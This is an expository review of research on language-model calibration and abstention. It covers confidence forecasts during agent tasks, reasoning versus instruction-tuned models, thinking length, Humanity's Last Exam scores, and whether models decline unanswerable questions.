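Partway through the work, confidence fell in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's. It fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the drop was a poor guide to whether a run would succeed. In the SWE-bench Verified experiment, the Sonnet models' confidence rose instead, perhaps because they were assessing their own ongoing work, while GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 were reading another agent's unfinished solution.

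How much a forecast improves during a task may depend on how easily the model can change course. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6, state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The AUROC averaged no more than 0.60 at that point and 0.85 at the end. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that need persistent web searching, 87% of runs changed search direction at least once, so an early confidence score often referred to an approach that the model later dropped. Three of the models also did programming tasks, where earlier changes to files limit later options, and the AUROC on these was already between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through.

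### How good could an advance forecast be?

Even a perfect forecaster can't know how luck will affect a particular attempt. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates the skill of recognising which tasks are hard from the skill of telling which attempts at the same task will fail. An ordinary AUROC mixes the two. Before the first step, all attempts at a task look the same, so an advance forecast can show only the first skill. In the ten-offer example, a perfect forecaster would say 80% for five offers and 20% for the others, and its AUROC would be 0.8. If every task were equally hard, the AUROC would be 0.5. Some of the low scores on SWE-bench Pro may therefore reflect tasks of similar difficulty. But weak models do badly even when they can watch an attempt unfold. Without special training, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 0.46 and 0.58 in Hathidara's three simulated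 environments, using its confidence at every step.

Repeated attempts give a better estimate of the true chance of success than a single attempt. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) ran each model 32 times on every task in two command-line benchmarks and compared the results with forecasts the models made from the task description alone. The large open-weight model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on the easier benchmark and 15 on the harder one. The small Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38 and 41 points, and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further for command-line work, by 22 and 24.

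The larger model's forecasts are more accurate mostly because it is better at the tasks. On the easier benchmark, success rates ranged from 42% for Qwen3.5-9B to 73% for GLM-5.2, but every model's average forecast was between about 77% and 86%. On one task, these two models both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2's forecasts were slightly worse than a simple baseline. Their Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better). Forecasting the model's actual average success rate, 72.8%, for every task would have scored 0.728 × 0.272 = 0.198, although this requires knowing the average in advance.

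Most of these experiments used public programming benchmarks, and the models may have seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training. A model could then succeed from memory, or be confident because a task looks familiar. Either would make its forecasts a poor guide to how it would do on new work.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMonitor*, used a new set of tasks in simulated homes, such as finding some bread, eating it and then lying down. They tested eight recent models on 100 tasks with high reasoning effort. Before acting, each model predicted which parts of the task it would complete and gave its confidence that this prediction was exactly right. These are four of the results:

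| Model | AUROC before acting | ECE before acting | ECE after finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Across all eight models, AUROC before acting ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, well above the scores on SWE-bench Pro. This may be partly because the models were better, but the tasks also varied more in difficulty, from a single gesture to a sequence of several goals, which makes failures easier to predict. GPT-6 Luna had the highest AUROC but was much less well calibrated than GPT-6.1 Terra. A simple rescaling of the confidence scores, fitted on other tasks, reduced every model's calibration error before acting to between 0.07 and 0.13.

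The models still expected near-complete success before they began. Some of their overconfidence was hard to avoid, because the simulator was programmed to cause problems, such as making the robot drop an object, in about half of the runs. The models couldn't foresee a particular accident, though a well-calibrated forecaster would allow for the chance of one. All eight models had lower calibration error after the task than before it, but Yang and colleagues found that the models still generally overestimated how much they had completed, even when given the final scene and a full record of their actions.

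## Does the confidence stated after thinking match the results?

Confidence stated after thinking ought to be more accurate than a forecast made beforehand, because the model's trace now contains the facts it recalled, the alternatives it considered and any mistakes it noticed. Three groups tested this in 2025, and their results seem to disagree. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable instruction-tuned models in 33 of 36 comparisons. Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models were overconfident and that longer thinking made this worse. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, in *Thinking Out Loud*, found large improvements on mathematics and science but mixed results on factual questions.

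### Reasoning models and their instruction-tuned counterparts

Yoon's team compared six reasoning models, all with about 32 billion parameters, with instruction-tuned models from the same four families. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets were factual (TriviaQA and NonambigQA), and the others were the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. After answering, the model had to reason about its confidence and then choose one of the ten confidence classes. Three of the reasoning models rarely reasoned about their confidence on their own, so the team inserted a sentence into their traces to prompt this reasoning.

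Here are the results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, followed by those for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek distilled from R1's traces:

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| NonambigQA | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 66.9% → 78.5% | 0.094 → 0.105 | 0.806 → 0.842 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 56.0% → 64.6% | 0.230 → 0.039 | 0.636 → 0.654 |
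| SuperGPQA, mathematics | 48.5% → 59.2% | 0.230 → 0.115 | 0.621 → 0.677 |
| SuperGPQA, other subjects | 33.3% → 40.1% | 0.431 → 0.245 | 0.522 → 0.537 |

The two models were about equally accurate on TriviaQA, so better answers can't explain the fall in calibration error there. The instruction-tuned model chose one of the top two confidence classes for more than 80% of the questions. The reasoning model spread its ratings over more classes, and when its confidence was above 60%, it was right about as often as it predicted. But it rarely gave a confidence below 55%, so it was badly overconfident on the harder sets.

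For this pair, AUROC improved much less than ECE. On the non-mathematical SuperGPQA questions, the reasoning model's calibration error was almost 50% lower than the instruction-tuned model's, but its AUROC of 0.537 was barely better than chance. It stated lower confidence than the instruction-tuned model but was hardly better at giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. Other pairs showed larger gains in AUROC. On TriviaQA, it was 0.675 for GLM-4 and 0.777 for its reasoning counterpart, GLM-Z1.

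The count of 33 is slightly too high. The three exceptions the paper discusses are cases where the reasoning model had a lower AUROC, but R1-Distill-Qwen also had a higher ECE on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, which would bring the count down to 32. The preprint also gives identical figures for QwQ and for Qwen3 with thinking on, to three decimal places on every benchmark, although these are different models. One set is presumably a copying error, which puts six of the 36 comparisons in doubt.

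In a separate test, models stated their confidence only as a phrase such as "highly likely". Turning thinking on lowered Qwen3's expected calibration error from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA. Both modes use the same weights, so this is good evidence that the thinking itself improves calibration.

### How the trace changes confidence

To find out when the improvement happens, Yoon's team cut traces short, as in the Cleisthenes example, at eleven points from no reasoning to the full text. The reasoning models' scores mostly improved steadily. For GLM-Z1 on TriviaQA, each additional tenth of the trace lowered ECE by about 0.016 and raised AUROC by about 0.026. The instruction-tuned models generally showed no clear trend as they wrote out their working. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before they wrote any working.

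The team also tested which parts of the trace matter. They had GPT-4.1 remove certain kinds of text from R1-Distill-Qwen's traces, and then asked the model for its answer and confidence based on the edited version. In one trace, the model considers which country has the Order of the Elephant as its highest honour. It thinks of Denmark, wonders about Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and returns to Denmark without being completely sure. With the alternatives and backtracking removed, the trace says little more than that the order is associated with the Danish royal family. These are the results on TriviaQA:

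| Trace | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Explicit reasoning about confidence made little difference. Without the hedging phrases, the model became more overconfident but separated right answers from wrong ones better. This was because it stated either 95% or 65% confidence for nearly all its answers, and the ones at 95% were usually right. Without alternatives and backtracking in its reasoning trace, the model was no better calibrated than with no trace.

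The edit kept only the text that supported the final answer, so it removed every competing answer the model had considered. The model's confidence clearly depends on whether its trace contains competing answers, but considering more of them wouldn't necessarily make the confidence more accurate.

Instruction-tuned models also stated their confidence more accurately when given three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces as examples to imitate. GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved less, from 0.135 to 0.091 on TriviaQA and from 0.309 to 0.269 on NonambigQA. AUROC also rose, which wouldn't happen if the models had only copied a more modest tone and lowered all their confidence scores equally. Long reasoning can therefore make stated confidence more accurate even in a model that wasn't trained to reason this way.

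### Overconfidence on hard questions

Mei's team measured how well the stated confidence of four reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) matched their results. They did not compare these with non-reasoning models. Each model gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The team averaged the results over four styles of prompt, and the choice of style made little difference.

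All four models were right more than 90% of the time on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and on a selection from MMLU. They were well calibrated on both. Accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower on StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated steps, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It was below 40% on SimpleQA. The models were poorly calibrated on these last three, with confidence typically above 85%. Gemini and o3-mini were the most overconfident. Claude was the best calibrated overall, though DeepSeek-R1 did better on StrategyQA and GPQA.

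Good calibration on the easy benchmarks may only reflect high accuracy. To test for this, Mei and colleagues calculated the correlation between accuracy and ECE across the five benchmarks. If a model gives the same confidence $c$ to everything and is right with frequency $a$, where $a$ is below $c$, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = c - a$$

and the correlation is exactly −1. Gemini's correlation was −1, DeepSeek-R1's and o3-mini's were close to it, and Claude's was −0.69. The team concludes that the confidence of most of these models can't be trusted where their accuracy is low.

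However, the correlation between accuracy and ECE can be −1 even when a model's confidence varies with difficulty. Suppose a model's confidence falls half as fast as its accuracy, so that $c = 0.45 + 0.5a$. It states 90% when it is right 90% of the time, and 60% when it is right 30% of the time. If it is overconfident throughout, its ECE is $0.45 - 0.5a$, so the correlation is still −1. A strong negative correlation only shows that confidence falls less than accuracy does, and here it comes from just five data points per model.

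Mei and colleagues also compare these models with the original GPT-4 before its training on human feedback, and report that it had a much lower ECE of "0.7" on part of MMLU. This must be a percentage (0.007 on the scale used for the other results), since an error of 0.7 would be far worse than the reasoning models' errors. The comparison is still misleading, because the GPT-4 figure is based on token probabilities, while the others are based on the confidence that models stated in words.

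### Better calibration through better answers

Zeng and colleagues tested models at successive stages of training. Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3 are instruction-tuned. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned to reason by imitating R1, and Skywork-OR1-32B is the same distilled model with further reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 had reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. The table gives the ECE of each:

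| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 | 0.570 | 0.136 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 | 0.354 | 0.082 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.446 | 0.352 | 0.298 | 0.427 | 0.160 |
| LiveBench logic puzzles | 0.472 | 0.152 | 0.074 | 0.389 | 0.081 |
| SimpleQA | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 | 0.515 | 0.324 |
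| FreshQA | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 | 0.356 | 0.299 |

On the four reasoning benchmarks, the distilled model was better calibrated than the instruction-tuned one, and further reinforcement learning improved calibration again. The 14-billion-parameter models followed the same pattern. Skywork-OR1 was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and DeepCoder, its 14-billion-parameter equivalent, on programming, but both became better calibrated on other subjects too.

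A model can reduce its calibration error by lowering its confidence or by getting more answers right. The published figures make it possible to estimate how much each contributed. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is simply its average confidence $\bar{c}$ minus its accuracy $\bar{a}$, so

$$\bar{c} = \bar{a} + \mathrm{ECE}$$

If the model is underconfident at some confidence levels, its average confidence is lower than this estimate. These models were mostly overconfident, so the estimate should be close.

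On AIME, Qwen2.5-32B was right 9.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.752, so its average confidence was about 85%. R1-Distill-Qwen was right 65.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.240, which implies an average confidence of about 90%. The distilled model was therefore slightly more confident, but its calibration was better because its accuracy rose far more than its confidence. On GPQA-Diamond, average confidence similarly rose only from about 81% to 84%, while accuracy rose from 39% to 63%.

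Reinforcement learning was sometimes associated with lower confidence. In these tests, Skywork-OR1 scored 51.3% on AIME, below the distilled model it was trained from, but its average confidence was only about 70%. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3, but its confidence was lower, at about 77% compared with 84%. The two DeepSeek models differ in more than their reinforcement learning, so this comparison doesn't show whether it caused the lower confidence.

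The reasoning models' stated confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, which higher accuracy alone doesn't guarantee. Among the three 32B models, AUROC on AIME was 0.695 for the non-reasoning model and 0.813 and 0.928 for the two reasoning models. On GPQA-Diamond, it rose from 0.603 to about 0.79 for both reasoning models. On SuperGPQA, it hardly changed, from 0.644 to 0.659 and 0.665.

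Zeng and colleagues report that the distilled models often did worse on AUPRC-N, which measures how well low confidence picks out wrong answers. This comparison is probably misleading, because confidence assigned at random would score about the same as the model's share of wrong answers, and that share falls as accuracy rises. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.668, when random confidence would have scored about 0.61. R1-Distill-Qwen scored 0.630, but its confidence was far more useful for finding mistakes, because random confidence would have scored only about 0.37.

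On factual questions, the distilled models were worse calibrated than the instruction-tuned ones. Part of the difference could arise because the instruction-tuned models declined to answer more questions, and the calculation left those out. Zeng's team therefore also compared the models on the questions that all models of a given size had answered. Across both factual benchmarks, ECE on these questions was 0.591 for Qwen2.5-32B, 0.640 for R1-Distill-Qwen and 0.600 for Skywork-OR1, with accuracy close to 17% for all three. The distilled model was more overconfident than Qwen2.5-32B but no more accurate. On SimpleQA, AUROC was about 0.61 for all three, so thinking did not improve the models' ability to recognise mistakes.

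DeepSeek-R1 did better. On the questions that both DeepSeek models answered, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 34.6% and ECE fell from 0.496 to 0.317. This could be because R1 is much larger or because it was itself trained with reinforcement learning, whereas the small models began by copying R1's text, and perhaps its confident tone, without its knowledge. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of seven models, found that distillation changed the models' internal confidence but not necessarily how decisive their answers sounded.

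### Why the same two models gave opposite results

Yoon's and Zeng's teams both compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. On factual questions, the reasoning model was much better calibrated in Yoon's tests but worse calibrated in Zeng's. One difference between the tests is how hard the questions were. Both models got over 70% of the TriviaQA questions right but only 5% to 7% of the SimpleQA questions, so a model that rarely states less than 55% confidence is fairly well calibrated on TriviaQA and very badly calibrated on SimpleQA.

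The other difference is how the researchers asked for confidence. Yoon's models chose among ten named classes, while Zeng's gave a percentage. Yoon's team repeated their test with the models giving a probability directly, and most of the reasoning model's advantage in calibration disappeared:

| ECE | Ten classes | Plain number |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.042 | 0.184 |
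| NonambigQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.297 | 0.374 |
| NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.195 | 0.380 |

On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE than GLM-4 when confidence was stated using ten classes (0.209 versus 0.246), but a higher ECE when it was stated as plain numbers (0.306 versus 0.217).

By the same estimate as before, R1-Distill-Qwen's average confidence on TriviaQA was about 77% when it chose a class and 90% when it gave a number, although its accuracy was almost the same. The instruction-tuned model's average confidence with classes was about 85%. Asking for a number instead of a class therefore raised the reasoning model's confidence by about 13 points, more than the roughly 8-point difference between the two models when both chose classes. Perhaps the named classes show that low confidence is an acceptable answer, but the experiment doesn't test this.

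The reasoning models did much better on discrimination. When the models gave plain numbers, the reasoning model had the higher AUROC in all four pairs on both factual benchmarks. For the Qwen2.5 pair, AUROC rose from 0.735 to 0.806 on TriviaQA and from 0.672 to 0.770 on NonambigQA. This is the more valuable improvement because rescaling the confidence scores can't produce it.

Yoon's and Mei's results are also compatible for a simpler reason. Yoon's team asked whether reasoning models are better calibrated than other models, while Mei's team asked whether they are well calibrated. On NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had a clear advantage over the instruction-tuned model even though its confidence was almost 20 points too high. Yoon's team acknowledges that its reasoning models still tended to state high confidence and were much worse calibrated on harder questions.

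### Does longer thinking make a model more confident?

The findings on reasoning length seem contradictory at first. On the two science benchmarks, Zeng's team found that models were less accurate and less confident when their traces were longer, and DeepSeek-R1's confidence dropped especially sharply. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports the same strong negative correlation on tasks with more than one solution, where models are scored on how many they find. It also reports that as tasks became more complex, confidence fell when models wrote long chains of thought but stayed high when they wrote short ones. Yet Mei's team found that letting models reason at greater length made them more confident.

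The first two results compare different questions, and models write more about the questions they find hard. Mei's result compares the same questions at different levels of effort. Suppose that at low effort a model writes 1,000 tokens on an easy question and states 95% confidence, then writes 5,000 on a hard one and states 70%. At high effort, it writes 2,000 tokens on the easy question and states 97%, then writes 10,000 on the hard one and states 78%. At both levels, the model is less confident after the longer trace, but more thinking raises its confidence on each question. A long trace can therefore be a useful warning to a user even if making every trace longer would increase overconfidence.

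Mei and colleagues tested low, medium and high effort with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Averaged over all the benchmarks, more effort actually improved calibration as well as accuracy, which the paper's headline conclusion leaves out. The effect depended on whether the extra thinking produced more right answers:

- On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5%.
- On StrategyQA, neither changed much.
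- On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

Average confidence probably rose even on GPQA. If both figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, accuracy rose by about 5 points more than the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank, so confidence must have risen by about 5 points. The gap still shrank because accuracy rose by more than confidence did. On SimpleQA, where a model either recalls an obscure fact or doesn't, the extra thinking raised confidence without producing many more right answers.

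The team also looked at the questions a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. That average rose by 7 percentage points from low to high effort for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Mei and colleagues cite research in which people similarly became more confident when given extra time, even when their answers stayed the same.

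This test can only detect harm, because any increase in confidence on questions the model always gets wrong will look like a mistake. If confidence rose even more on right answers, the model would have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Mei's team did not report AUROC, which measures this ability, so their results can't show whether this happened.

Yoon's team made models keep thinking after they had finished by adding the word "Wait" to the end of completed traces, but this did not reliably improve calibration. In their truncation test, confidence became more accurate as the model approached its own stopping point. Beyond that point, the model may produce no new considerations and only repeat the case for an answer it has already chosen.

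Two other papers find that larger thinking budgets lead to overconfidence, but they add little to Mei's result. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) sets budgets with instructions in the prompt, such as telling the model to answer directly, so it changes the model's task as well as the amount of thinking. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) had models judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, which is a different skill from judging one's own answer. Recent reasoning models got 48.7% of these judgments right, and larger budgets made them worse, while models that could search for evidence reached 89.3%. This does fit the pattern on SimpleQA, where thinking longer can't make up for missing information.

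### Asking for a second look

A model that first overstates its confidence might lower it after reviewing its own reasoning. Mei and colleagues gave the question, reasoning trace and answer to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. One version of the request was neutral, another told the fresh copy to find flaws in the reasoning, and a third did the same but hid the first copy's stated confidence. The fresh copy could not change the answer.

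With the neutral request, average ECE across GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA rose slightly. Both requests to find flaws lowered it, with the largest drop on SimpleQA. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became less overconfident, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been the best calibrated of the models, became more so. The share of its answers with confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. A general push towards caution doesn't explain this, since it might have made Claude too cautious instead. Mei's team suggests that undisclosed details of how Claude works may be the cause, but this explains little.

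Zeng and colleagues tried a simpler review, asking the model to assess its confidence in a second turn of the same conversation. This raised DeepSeek-R1's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.324 to 0.551. Mei's reviews had helped the same model on SimpleQA, most of all when it was asked to find flaws. The wording could account for much of the difference, because Mei's neutral request also increased the average error on SimpleQA. On FreshQA, which includes questions with false premises, Zeng's second turn helped the smaller models. For example, it lowered Skywork-OR1's ECE from 0.442 to 0.370.

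Telling a reviewer to look for flaws may lower its confidence whether or not there are any, as it did for GPT-5.2-Codex in the programming tests. Lower confidence improves the ECE of any overconfident model, so Mei's results don't show whether DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini found the flaws in their wrong answers or only became less confident in all their answers.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

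Most of the models in these three studies are from 2024 and early 2025. The most widely reported calibration scores for newer models come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Models give an answer and a percentage for their confidence. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes how the company scores them. Its measure squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root:

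$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

RMS error gives more weight to large gaps than ECE does. If half the answers fall in a bin with a gap of 0.2 and half in a bin with a gap of 0.6, the ECE is 0.40 but the RMS error is 0.45. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the earlier tables, though RMS error is never lower than ECE computed with the same bins.

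The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results from 18 February 2026. The last column adds accuracy and calibration error, which gives an upper limit on the model's average confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Average confidence at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
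| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 89% |

When Scale AI first published the benchmark in January 2025, every model had accuracy below 10% and calibration error above 80%. The best models of early 2026 did much better on both, but much of the improvement in calibration came from getting more answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, but its calibration error was slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6's.

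A less accurate model can be better calibrated than a more accurate one. On Scale AI's list from August 2025, one model had an accuracy of 20.3% and a calibration error of 34%, so its average confidence was at most 54%. All six models above had higher calibration errors, including the three that were considerably more accurate.

HLE probably makes models look more overconfident than they are in ordinary use, because its creators kept only questions that several leading models had failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. If a test keeps only the 20 it got wrong, the model's confidence on that test will still be 80%, but its accuracy will be zero. The effect is weaker for models released after the questions were chosen, since they don't always fail the same ones. SimpleQA has a similar bias, because its creators selected questions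 that GPT-4 had answered wrongly at least once. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier findings that larger models, like people, tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Results from the hardest benchmarks may therefore not apply to everyday questions.

Mistakes in the answer key also count against a model, because a confident right answer that doesn't match the key scores as a confident mistake. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of HLE's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. But errors in these two subjects could explain only a small part of a 50-point calibration error.

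Stronger models have since replaced the ones in the table, but when Yang, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna and seven other recent models, they still found overconfidence after a task was finished. Their simulated household tasks are too different from exam questions to show whether newer models would do better on HLE.

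## Do reasoning models admit when they cannot answer?

A model that states 20% confidence has still given an answer, and sometimes it should decline instead. Suppose a dog owner tells a chatbot that the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The chatbot should ask for the weight or explain how to calculate the dose, because any specific number of milligrams would be based on a made-up weight.

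A model may be unable to answer for several reasons. The question may lack information, as the dog owner's question lacks the dog's weight. It may have a false premise, like asking whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. It may be about something nobody knows, such as an unsolved problem. Or the answer may exist, but the model never learned it or can't recall it. Only this last case tests whether a model knows the limits of its own memory. Any careful reader can see that the dog's weight is missing without knowing anything about the model. A model could therefore be good at spotting flawed questions and still be bad at recognising gaps in its knowledge.

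### A benchmark of unanswerable questions

The dog question comes from *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2025). They tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. Most of the unanswerable questions lack information, have false premises, ask for opinions or have no known answer. Some ask about events after the models' training data ended, which comes closer to testing a model's knowledge of its own memory. To create unanswerable mathematics and science questions, the team deleted everything before the final question, so a word problem about apples might ask only how many are left.

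The team counted a reply as an abstention if it said "I don't know", asked for clarification, challenged the premise or gave clear caveats. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged whether each reply was an abstention. The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was generally high.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of a test sample. It recognised 83% of the real abstentions, and 86% of the replies it marked as abstentions really were. These figures imply that it also mistook about 9% of direct answers for abstentions. If a model's true abstention rate is $R$, the measured rate will be about

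$$0.83R + 0.09(1-R) = 0.09 + 0.74R$$

A true difference of 20 points between two models would therefore appear as about 15. Errors like these make differences look smaller if the judge's error rates are the same for both models. But the test sample contained replies only from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so it doesn't show how well the judge handles replies from reasoning models.

Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to close to zero on medical questions from which the team had removed the patient's details. Average recall did not improve with model size and was almost the same for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

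Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning training by comparing R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B with the instruction-tuned models they were made from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on most. When a question lacked necessary information, they often invented it.

Thinking for longer didn't consistently make models more likely to abstain. When s1.1's reasoning was cut off at five points between 512 and 4,096 tokens, the model got more of the answerable questions right with more thinking, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed the same trend, while the results for o1 were mixed.

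The judge normally received only the final reply. When it also received the reasoning traces, it found more expressions of doubt, including some where the model went on to give a definite answer. But precision fell, especially for s1.1, which had learned to write "wait" and criticise its own work. The model also expressed doubt about sound questions, so doubt in a trace doesn't always mean the model has found a flaw.

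Another experiment compared versions of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, that its developers had released from each stage of training. Imitating example answers and then learning from preferences made the 8-billion-parameter model abstain more in most kinds of cases. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention dropped sharply after the imitation stage. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reduced abstention overall, as one would expect from a reward that gives nothing for "I don't know". The gains from the first two stages may be overstated, since Tülu's training data included examples from one of the benchmark's sources.

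A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall in both reasoning and ordinary models, with little loss of precision. The models could therefore recognise more flawed questions than they normally abstained on.

### How general is the drop?

The 24% figure comes from only two open models, both of which learned to reason by imitating traces instead of through reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with six model families, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models were worse at declining unanswerable questions than at answering the others, while the reverse was generally true of the instruction-tuned versions. Part of this contrast could arise because reasoning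 makes answers more accurate, even if it leaves abstention unchanged.

The team also tested people, who did better than all the reasoning models at identifying unanswerable questions. But the people had an easier task, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and chose between two buttons marked "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable".

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reports results for two much larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. V3 declined 58.4% of the unanswerable questions on the paper's main test, and R1 declined 52.2%. On a second benchmark, V3 declined 31.2% and R1 declined 9.1%. R1 also wrongly declined fewer answerable questions on both, so it seems more inclined to answer in general. The two models differ in other ways besides reasoning training, so that training may not explain the gap. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a benchmark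 of questions that involve images or long documents, reports limited abstention even in newer frontier models.

### Do models notice the flaw and answer anyway?

In the tests by Tsvilodub and colleagues, reasoning models mentioned that information was missing within about the first quarter of the trace, and then carried on. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, investigated this behaviour in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used mathematics problems made unsolvable by removing or changing a key detail. One problem was to find the value of an expression containing the undefined symbol ⊗. They prompted the models to write "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable.

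The models declined to answer between 17% (R1-Distill-Llama-8B) and 54% (Qwen3-14B) of the 284 unsolvable problems in the test set. They failed in two ways. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, made up the missing details and gave an answer on 28% of the problems, and used up its 10,000 tokens without reaching a conclusion on 55%. Running out of tokens wastes computation but is less likely to mislead a user than a confident wrong answer.

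Liu and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that the models had recognised the flaws:

- They interrupted the failed traces at various points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the traces that never reached a conclusion, the model said "I don't know" at one or more of these points.
- They asked the model at the same points to explain why the problem was unsolvable, and it often gave a correct explanation.
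- They trained probes to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using the model's activations. By the end of the trace, most of the probes were right over 80% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

The explanations are weaker evidence than they look, because the model is told in the request that the problem has a flaw and may not have noticed it before then. The probes are less reliable on unfamiliar problems. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of probe for two 14-billion-parameter models. It wrongly flagged 3% to 6% of solvable problems when they were similar to the ones used to set its threshold, but 31% to 41% on two less familiar test sets. The probes must partly have learned features of particular problem sets. The first experiment is the most convincing of the three, and it suggests that these models often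 consider declining to answer but don't settle on it.

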